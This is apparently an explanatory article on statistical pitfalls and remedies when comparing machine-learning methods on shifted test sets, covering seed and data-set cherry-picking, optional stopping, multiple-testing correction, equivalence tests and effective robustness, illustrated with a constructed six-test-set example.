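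Adding seeds does not remove the advantage a method gains when its epoch is chosen by test accuracy. Within one run, no other epoch can have higher test accuracy. If researchers compared a method with itself on the same runs, choosing epochs by test accuracy for one copy and by validation accuracy for the other, no paired difference would be negative. With five seeds, the first copy would almost always win all five comparisons, and the difference would usually be significant in a t-test.

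Kalischek and colleagues also found that no method significantly beat standard training on the truly shifted test sets. That result is weaker than it sounds because their test ranks the methods within each data set, so its sample is a handful of data sets, not the ten runs. One variant that trains on heavily altered images scored 63.5% on sketches against 56.0% for standard training, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.0 points over ten runs. That difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but it was not significant in the ranking across data sets.

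### The best of eight methods

MMDG-Bench, the May 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, applies DomainBed's approach to models that combine inputs such as video and sound. It compares nine methods, including standard training, on six data sets, which required training 7,402 networks. On every data set, Dong and colleagues tried each method with its default settings and ten random configurations, chose one by training-domain validation, and ran it with three seeds.

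Dong and colleagues examine seed variation most closely on HAC, a collection of videos in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. With video and sound, the best specialised method, MOOSA, averaged 70.95% accuracy and standard training 68.93%. The 2.02-point gap is comparable to the standard deviations between seeds, 1.26 and 1.59 points, and they conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains.

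They also ranked the nine methods separately under each seed. SimMMDG and MOOSA always took the first two places and one method was always last, but most of the others changed rank from seed to seed. MOOSA beat standard training under all three seeds, which is not apparent from comparing the gap with the standard deviations. Even so, three wins out of three give a one-sided p-value of 0.125, and an unpaired Welch test on the published averages gives about 0.08.

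Both p-values are too small because MOOSA was picked as the best of eight specialised methods after the results were known. With the published spread and three seeds, each method's average accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all eight methods were exactly as good as standard training, the highest of eight independent averages would be expected to lie about 1.2 points above the true accuracy, which is more than half of the 2.02-point gap.

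Other results in the benchmark fit this reading. When Dong and colleagues replaced the video and audio networks with transformers, MOOSA scored 73.81% on HAC, below standard training at 74.73%, and a different method, JAT, came first with 76.23%. With the original networks, another method, MBCD, beat standard training by 5.1 points on kitchen videos but came last of the nine methods on the motor-fault data. The kitchen gain may well be real, but a researcher could have reported almost any of these methods as an improvement by choosing the data set and the network.

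### Picking seeds

Researchers sometimes train with many seeds and report only the good ones. Suppose they train with ten seeds, adaptation makes no difference, and they keep the five seeds with the largest paired differences. The coin-toss test is significant if all five are wins, which happens whenever at least five of the original ten are wins. The probability of this is 62%, compared with 3.1% without this selection.

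Dropping a single run can move a p-value below 0.05. Adaptation lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on set D under seed 2, and the one-sided p-value for D was 0.061. If the researchers excluded seed 2 as a failed run, the average gain would rise from 0.60 to 0.83 points and the p-value would fall to 0.027. Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a crashed machine. A rule for excluding them is harmless if the researchers wrote it down beforehand and apply it to both methods without looking at the gains.

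Comparing the new method's best seed with an average baseline exaggerates the gain more on shifted data than on ordinary data. The highest of ten normally distributed values averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Jordan found that true accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 0.257 points across runs, so the best of ten runs would on average score about 0.4 points above the method's mean.

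### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Training one more model after a near miss is a more tempting mistake, and many researchers would do it on set D, where the p-value is 0.061. A sixth paired difference of only 0.16 points would bring the p-value below 0.05. If adaptation had no effect on D, and its gains varied between seeds as much as the first five did, a sixth seed would gain at least that much about 41% of the time.

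Statisticians call this optional stopping. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of the psychologists questioned admitted to adding data until the results looked good. Training one more model is easier than recruiting more volunteers, so there is little reason to expect the practice to be rarer in machine learning.

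The false-positive rate depends on how often researchers look at the p-value. Looking after every seed from the fifth to the twentieth means sixteen tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%, by the formula that *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies to repeated testing. The true rate is much lower because each test reuses the earlier seeds, so the results mostly agree. For the coin-toss test, the exact rates can be calculated by counting sequences of wins and losses. The table assumes a method with no effect and researchers who stop at the first p-value below 0.05.

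| Testing after every seed from the fifth up to | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 5 seeds (one test) | 3.1% |
| 8 seeds | 5.1% |
| 13 seeds | 7.9% |
| 20 seeds | 9.9% |

Testing again each time seeds are added can triple the false-positive rate, and the rate keeps growing with further tests. Researchers who never stop will eventually reach significance even if there is no real gain. The t-test is also affected. If researchers test at five seeds and, if the result is not significant, add five more and test again, the false-positive rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

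Researchers can test before all the seeds have run if they plan for it. The simplest way is to split the 5% significance level between the planned tests. With tests at five and ten seeds, each at 2.5%, the t-statistic at five seeds must exceed 2.78 instead of 2.13, so the observed gain must be 30% larger to be significant. Set A, with its p-value of 0.0057, would still pass.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a more efficient sequential test for comparing robot controllers when every trial is a success or a failure. Users fix a maximum number of trials, and the test spreads its 5% false-positive limit over them. In simulations with no real difference, an ordinary test applied after every trial exceeded that limit, and the sequential test did not. On a towel-folding task where one controller succeeded in 56% of trials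 and the other in 92%, the sequential test needed 19 to 23 of the 50 trials the team had run with each controller.

The savings disappear when the methods are close. For two controllers with success rates of 68% and 76%, the test reached no decision after 100 trials of each. Some sequential tests, including those based on E-variables, need no maximum number of trials, but they take more trials to reach a decision. On one simulated task with success rates of 40% and 56%, such a test needed 192 trials, while the test by Snyder and colleagues, with a limit of 500, needed 131. These tests use counts of successes, so they don't apply directly to paired accuracies. For a handful of training runs, two planned looks at the data are probably enough.

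### Dropping test sets

If the researchers in the constructed example left D, E and F out of the paper, C would pass BH along with A and B, just as it would if D, E and F were in a separate table. The average gain over the reported sets would be 0.50 points with a p-value of 0.012, compared with 0.26 points and 0.054 over all six. Readers would also not learn that adaptation lowers accuracy on F.

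Suppose researchers run six tests, keep only the three smallest p-values and apply BH at 5% to those three. Halving the family doubles every threshold, so they are in effect running BH at 10% on the original six. If the method gives no real gain and the six tests are independent, the chance of reporting a false gain is about 10%.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of data sets can change which method looks best. They evaluated 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets, then ranked the methods on smaller selections of those data sets. They describe four data sets as typical of published studies. By choosing which four to use, they could make any of 6 methods (46%) rank first and any of 10 (77%) rank in the top three. Using six data sets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.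 They count any small, unrepresentative selection as cherry-picking, intentional or not, and the distortion is the same either way.

Two other papers deliberately show how selecting data sets can make a weaker method look better. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) presents a method that beats the standard baseline on all twenty data sets it reports, although its losses on the full archive are generally larger than its wins. A one-sided sign test on twenty wins out of twenty gives a p-value of about one in a million. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees on 66 data sets. The trees are better on average, but reporting only the five data sets that most favour logistic regression supports the opposite claim.

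Selective reporting is easy under distribution shift because there are so many conditions to choose from; CIFAR-10-C alone has 75. A reader can sometimes notice missing results, for instance when a paper reports only 11 of the 15 corruption types. If the paper uses its own selection of shifts, the reader has no full list to compare it with.

### How well published claims hold up

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, to estimate how often such problems reach print. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation, the outlining of structures such as organs or tumours. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The typical lead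 over the runner-up was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner for the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that reported enough detail. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. They estimate that a classification paper would need at least eight times the usual 500 images to support a one-point lead in accuracy.

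These percentages are not the share of false claims, since a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong is probably right. The calculation depends on how often both methods classify an image correctly, which papers seldom report. Christodoulou and colleagues used 67%, a figure from other experiments, and adjusted it where the two methods' scores made it impossible. For two accurate methods, the adjustment assumes that they never misclassify the same image, which makes the lead look less certain than it probably is. With scores of 90% and 89% on 500 images, that assumption gives a 31% chance that the runner-up is as good. If both methods were right on 88% of the images, so that they disagreed on only 15, the chance would still be 10%, so the main finding still holds.

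The audit is lenient in another respect. Its probability accounts only for chance in which test images were sampled, not for training seeds, unequal tuning or dropped comparisons. In papers with those problems, the evidence may be weaker than the audit suggests, but this can't be determined from published numbers alone.

In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) reviewed a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, with two people reading each paper. Only 46 papers used significance tests, and 28 of those corrected for multiple tests. The median number of tests was 24, and one paper had 704. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no correction, a method that brings no improvement has a 71% chance of producing at least one false positive.

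Destefanis and colleagues found only one paper without any of the nine problems they checked for. Only 19 papers linked to their code, and 32 of the 83 papers for which it was relevant reported how much their results varied. The audit doesn't show how many of the conclusions are wrong, but it suggests that readers often couldn't find out, because the code that would show the tuning is missing. Neither audit is specifically about distribution shift. The closest to an audit in that area are DomainBed and MMDG-Bench, which reran the methods.

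### Remedies and their costs

**Equal tuning budgets** give the baseline as many trials as the new method, over a range of settings that suits it. This means spending computing time on a method the researchers hope to beat. Equal budgets can also be unfair to the new method, because a method with several extra settings needs more trials than standard training to find a good combination. A limit of ten random trials therefore doesn't affect all methods equally, although Dong and colleagues argue that it does. Researchers could report accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 trials to show whether the new method is still catching up with the baseline.

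**Selecting models without labels from the shifted test set** usually lowers the reported accuracy. In DomainBed, standard training scored 1.9 points less with training-domain validation than with oracle selection, which uses test-domain labels. Researchers who need some shifted labels can reserve one shifted test set for tuning and leave it out of the results. In the constructed example, tuning on A would leave five sets in the family. The smallest p-value would then be B's, 0.0109, slightly above its threshold of 0.0100, and no gain would be significant. Giving up one test set is a large loss for a paper with six but a small one for a paper with thirty.

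**A fixed list of comparisons and seeds** takes very little effort to write. It should name the test sets, the number of seeds, the direction of each test and the rule for excluding failed runs, and it should have a date that readers can check. If an unplanned result looks interesting, such as the gain on C, the researchers then have to train five new models and test C alone on those. If the true gain is the 0.40 points they observed, the new test has only about a 60% chance of confirming it.

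**Repeating the tuning inside each seed** keeps one lucky search from favouring the method in all five paired differences, but it takes more computation than the other remedies. DomainBed repeated its search three times, training 15,300 networks each time. MMDG-Bench tuned once per method and data set, using 11 runs to choose a setting and two more for the extra seeds. Repeating the search under each of the three seeds would have taken 33 runs instead of 13.

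Tuning takes much less compute for test-time adaptation, because changing the adaptation settings doesn't require training a new model. With 20 settings and five seeds, the researchers in the constructed example would still train only five models. They would adapt each model 20 times on a reserved shifted set, choose the best setting for each model separately, and run that setting on the remaining test sets.

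## What a significant gain does and does not show

Researchers who tune both methods equally, fix their comparisons in advance and report all of them can trust their p-values more. Even then, a small p-value is only evidence that the average gain is above zero, and with enough seeds any real gain becomes significant. If paired differences have the same standard deviation as on set A (0.354 points), 79 seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 points, or ten more correct images in 10,000.

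### Testing against the smallest gain that matters

To show that a gain is useful as well as real, researchers can decide before training what the smallest worthwhile gain is, and test whether the method exceeds it. The null hypothesis is then that the true gain is no larger than this margin, and the t-statistic is

t = (mean gain − margin) / standard error.

Suppose the researchers in the constructed example would not use test-time adaptation for a gain of less than 0.3 points, because it takes so much extra computation. Testing whether the gain exceeds 0.3 points gives t = (0.70 − 0.30)/0.158 = 2.53 on set A, with a one-sided p-value of 0.032, and t = 0.91 on set B, with a p-value of 0.21. B's gain of 0.40 points is probably real but may be too small to justify the extra computation. The lower end of the 90% interval, 0.36 points for A and 0.17 for B, leads to the same conclusion because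 it is the largest margin that the gain would pass at the 5% level.

The number of seeds needed now depends on the distance between the true gain and the margin, and a small distance requires many seeds. If B's true gain is 0.40 points, showing that it exceeds 0.3 would take about 39 seeds. The six tests against the margin also need a correction. BH raises A's p-value from 0.032 to 0.19, so after correction none of the six sets shows a gain significantly above 0.3 points.

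A margin can come from costs, as here, or from the benchmark. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, the study of a robot-control model with and without an intervention, set its margin at 5 percentage points because success rates had drifted by about that much between identical launches. The paper notes that this margin describes what the benchmark can resolve, and that 5 points is 37% of the one effect it detected, so two methods within the margin may still differ noticeably.

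### The probability that one run beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a gain by P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B, so they don't need a margin in percentage points. They estimate it as the share of paired runs in which A scores higher. This probability is 0.5 when the methods are equally good. They call a result meaningful if the probability could plausibly exceed 0.75, a threshold that separated random fluctuations from published improvements on their five tasks.

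The decision depends on a 95% bootstrap interval for the probability.

- If the lower end is at or below 0.5, the result is not significant.
- If the upper end is at or below 0.75, the result is not meaningful, even if it is significant.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end above 0.75, they conclude that A is better.

The third rule is more lenient than it looks, because it only requires that the data don't rule out a probability above 0.75.

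Bouthillier and colleagues measured the error rates in simulations with 50 runs per method, using the variation they had found on their tasks.

| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

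The 90% in the second row comes from the threshold, which is set at about two standard deviations of a single run to match the typical published improvement. If the runs are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a win probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of only 0.95 standard deviations, which a threshold of two standard deviations will nearly always miss. A t-test's threshold falls as runs accumulate, so the table is not evidence that the new criterion beats a t-test.

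Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that researchers need 29 runs per method to keep false positives and false negatives at 5% each when method A has a 0.75 probability of beating method B. Their formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within pairs uses less information, so more runs are needed, and a binomial calculation gives about 40 pairs.

On set A the adapted model wins all five pairs, so the estimated probability of a win is 1. Every resample also contains only wins, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and set A passes. Three wins out of three would also pass. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this interval only for probabilities below 0.95, which excludes set A. An exact one-sided 95% lower bound for five wins out of five is 0.55, just above 0.5 and far below 0.75. Showing that the probability exceeds 0.75 would take 11 straight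 wins.

The result also depends on the pairing. If the researchers compare every adapted model on set A with every unadapted one, regardless of seed, the adapted model wins 18 of 25 comparisons, or 72%, which is below the threshold. The paired figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to adapt a model they have already trained, while the unpaired figure matters more to someone comparing an adapted model with an unadapted model from another laboratory. Neither figure measures the size of the wins. The adapted model also wins all five pairs on set B, where its average gain is little more than half of that on A.

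### Why a gain on shifted data need not be a gain in robustness

A method can score higher on a shifted test set simply because it is a better classifier in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted set, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on shifted data but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5.

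To separate the two effects, they measured 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among models trained in the standard way, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. They fitted a line to these models, on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, and defined effective robustness as

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

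where β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. A method that moves a model along the line has an effective robustness of zero, however much it raises shifted accuracy.

Most of the robustness techniques tested gave little or no gain over the line on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its advantage was small. Three such models scored 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, and another scored 0.23 points below it.

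Effective robustness is not enough by itself either. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it. This is the same as the paired difference in the constructed example. On a test of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images were 6.7 points above the line on average, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they were worse on the shifted frames too.

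Higher in-distribution accuracy could account for most of the significant gain on set A. If adaptation also raised accuracy by 0.5 points on an in-distribution test set, and ordinary models gain 1.2 points on A for every point they gain in distribution, the trend would account for 0.6 of the 0.7 points gained on A. The p-value would still be 0.0057, because the t-test on set A doesn't use in-distribution accuracies. If adaptation instead had no effect or did slight harm on in-distribution data, as it did under mild damage in the CIFAR-10-C experiments, all of the gain on A would lie beyond the trend.

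### How far the trend can be trusted

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variance between models on CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected the same way as CIFAR-10's, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line. This is another reason to be suspicious of a gain that comes with better tuning.

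The trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was weak for some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, notably Gaussian noise. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the unseen hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Effective robustness, which measures accuracy beyond what the trend predicts, means little on such a test set because there is no trend to predict from.

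Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found the reverse trend on several real data sets, where models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse under shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). Choosing a model by in-distribution validation, as discussed earlier, avoids using labels from the shifted data, but where the relation is inverse it will miss the models that do best under shift.

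*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. In an experiment on Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which colour misleads the classifier, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with a lot. It stayed positive when the labels were clean or when the researchers stopped training before the network had memorised the noisy ones.

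A trend that is positive over a whole test set can also be negative in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and searched for shifted examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, such as disease of the lining of the lungs.

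Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with negative correlations, so finding some is no surprise. But they checked each subset on models that had not been used to choose it, and neither random subsets nor the most misclassified images showed the same reversal. Subset sizes varied widely. On PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images. The preprint describes the positive trend as often an artifact of pooling, while the abstract published at NeurIPS says only that it can be one.

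*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026) audits the leading shifted data sets and finds that most still show the trend. It argues that this is because they lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model relying on misleading cues, so they can't test whether a method removes that reliance. On this view, a significant gain on such a data set may be real but still be little evidence that the method solves the problem it was designed for.

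By 2026, the trend is well established for many popular test sets, but researchers disagree about what it means and where it fails. They have to check it for their own shifted sets by plotting a range of ordinary models. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy, and notes that this differs from Taori's definition. The ratio can change as a model moves along the trend line, so it is mainly fair for comparing models with equal in-distribution accuracy, which the study obtains by matching saved checkpoints.

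### What a non-significant result shows

Adaptation produced no significant gain on D or E. The gain on D may still be the largest of all, since its 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 1.25 points. The 90% interval for E runs from −0.29 to 0.41 points, which rules out a large effect in either direction.

An equivalence test lets researchers turn this second kind of result into a claim. They fix a margin in advance and run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of that size and one against a gain of that size. If both are significant at the 0.05 level, they can say that the true difference is smaller than the margin. Both are significant exactly when the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. E passes with a margin of 0.5 points but fails with the 0.3 points chosen earlier, because its interval extends up to 0.41. The lower end is just above −0.3, so researchers who care only about harm could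 report the result as a non-inferiority test, which uses only the test against a loss.

A difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. With a mean gain of 0.1 points from 79 seeds and A's standard deviation, the 90% interval would be about 0.03 to 0.17, which is above zero but well within the equivalence margin of 0.3 points.

The robot study shows that equivalence is hard to establish even with a lot of data. It compared a learned correction with a script that simply moves the arm back to an earlier position, using 972 paired trials. In one analysis the script was 0.7 points better, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 4.0, which is within the margin of 5. There were four intervals for this comparison, from two rounds of trials and two ways of calculating the difference, and only this one stayed within the margin. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*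 therefore reports "no difference detected" and does not claim equivalence. It also notes that correcting for multiple comparisons, which it did not do, would have widened the intervals and put its other equivalence findings at risk.

Tsatsos (2026) draws the same distinction in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, here to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors of those models. On the successors made by distillation (training on another model's outputs), the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010, and all four 95% intervals included zero.

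Tsatsos calls this "similar observed accuracy, not demonstrated equivalence". The lower ends of the four intervals were −0.045, −0.034, −0.014 and −0.006. If an auditor could accept a loss of 0.02, the data would support reusing the probe in two of the model families but would not settle the question for the other two. Even that is optimistic, because each interval comes from eight test rounds that share most of their training data, which makes it too narrow.

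### Intervals for the winners only

A 95% interval misses the true gain in 5% of experiments, but misses are more common among the intervals that researchers choose to print. If a method has no effect and researchers print its interval only when the one-sided p-value is below 0.05, they will print it in 5% of experiments. Half of those printed intervals will lie entirely above zero and so miss the true gain.

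In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value. If BH at level α selects R of m results, each selected result gets an interval at level 1 − R × α/m instead of 1 − α. At α = 0.05, the intervals stay at 95% when BH selects every result and widen as it selects fewer.

In the constructed example, BH selects A and B out of six, so the confidence level is 1 − 2 × 0.05/6, or 98.3%. The critical value of t rises from 2.776 to 3.961, which makes the intervals 43% wider.

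| Test set | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval adjusted for selection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 to 1.14 | 0.07 to 1.33 |
| B | 0.10 to 0.70 | −0.03 to 0.83 |

B's adjusted interval includes zero even though B is significant after BH correction, because the selection used one-sided tests and the interval is two-sided. A one-sided bound at the same 98.3% level matches the tests and gives gains of at least 0.20 points on A and 0.05 on B. The guarantee is exact only for independent tests, and these tests are not independent. The adjustment also does not move the centre of each interval, so it does not correct the exaggeration of significant gains at low power.

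Reporting all six intervals avoids most of the problem because the researchers haven't picked out any of them. They still need the adjusted bounds for any gain they single out in the abstract.

### A model report for the constructed example

The table summarizes the constructed example. Its two columns of p-values come from separate families of six one-sided paired t-tests, one family for gains and one for losses, each corrected with BH.

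| Test set | Paired differences, seeds 1 to 5 (points) | Mean | 95% interval | Adjusted p, gain | Adjusted p, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 1.1, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.26 to 1.14 | 0.033 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.6, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.9, −0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.07 to 0.87 | 0.079 | 0.99 |
| D | 1.4, −0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.25 to 1.45 | 0.091 | 0.99 |
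| E | 0.4, −0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.06 | −0.39 to 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| F | −0.8, −0.3, −0.9, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.90 to −0.30 | 0.997 | 0.016 |

The accompanying text could read as follows.

Five classifiers were trained with different seeds. Each paired difference compares one classifier with and without test-time adaptation on the same images. The six test sets, both families of tests and the smallest useful gain of 0.3 points were chosen before training. Adaptation raised accuracy by 0.70 points on A and 0.40 on B. After adjustment for selection, these gains are at least 0.20 and 0.05 points, so neither is shown to reach the smallest useful gain. Adaptation lowered accuracy on F under all five seeds, by 0.60 points on average and by at least 0.17 after the same adjustment. The results on C and D are inconclusive. On E, a loss of more than 0.3 points is unlikely, but equivalence is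 not established. These findings assume that the paired differences are normally distributed. With sign-flip tests, no gain or loss remains significant after correction. The findings apply to new training runs on these six test sets, not to other shifts.

A real paper would also report both versions' accuracies on an in-distribution test set, the number of settings tried for each method, and the data used to choose among them. If the abstract has room for only one sentence, that sentence should include the drop on F, as in "Adaptation improved accuracy on two of six shifted test sets and reduced it on one."
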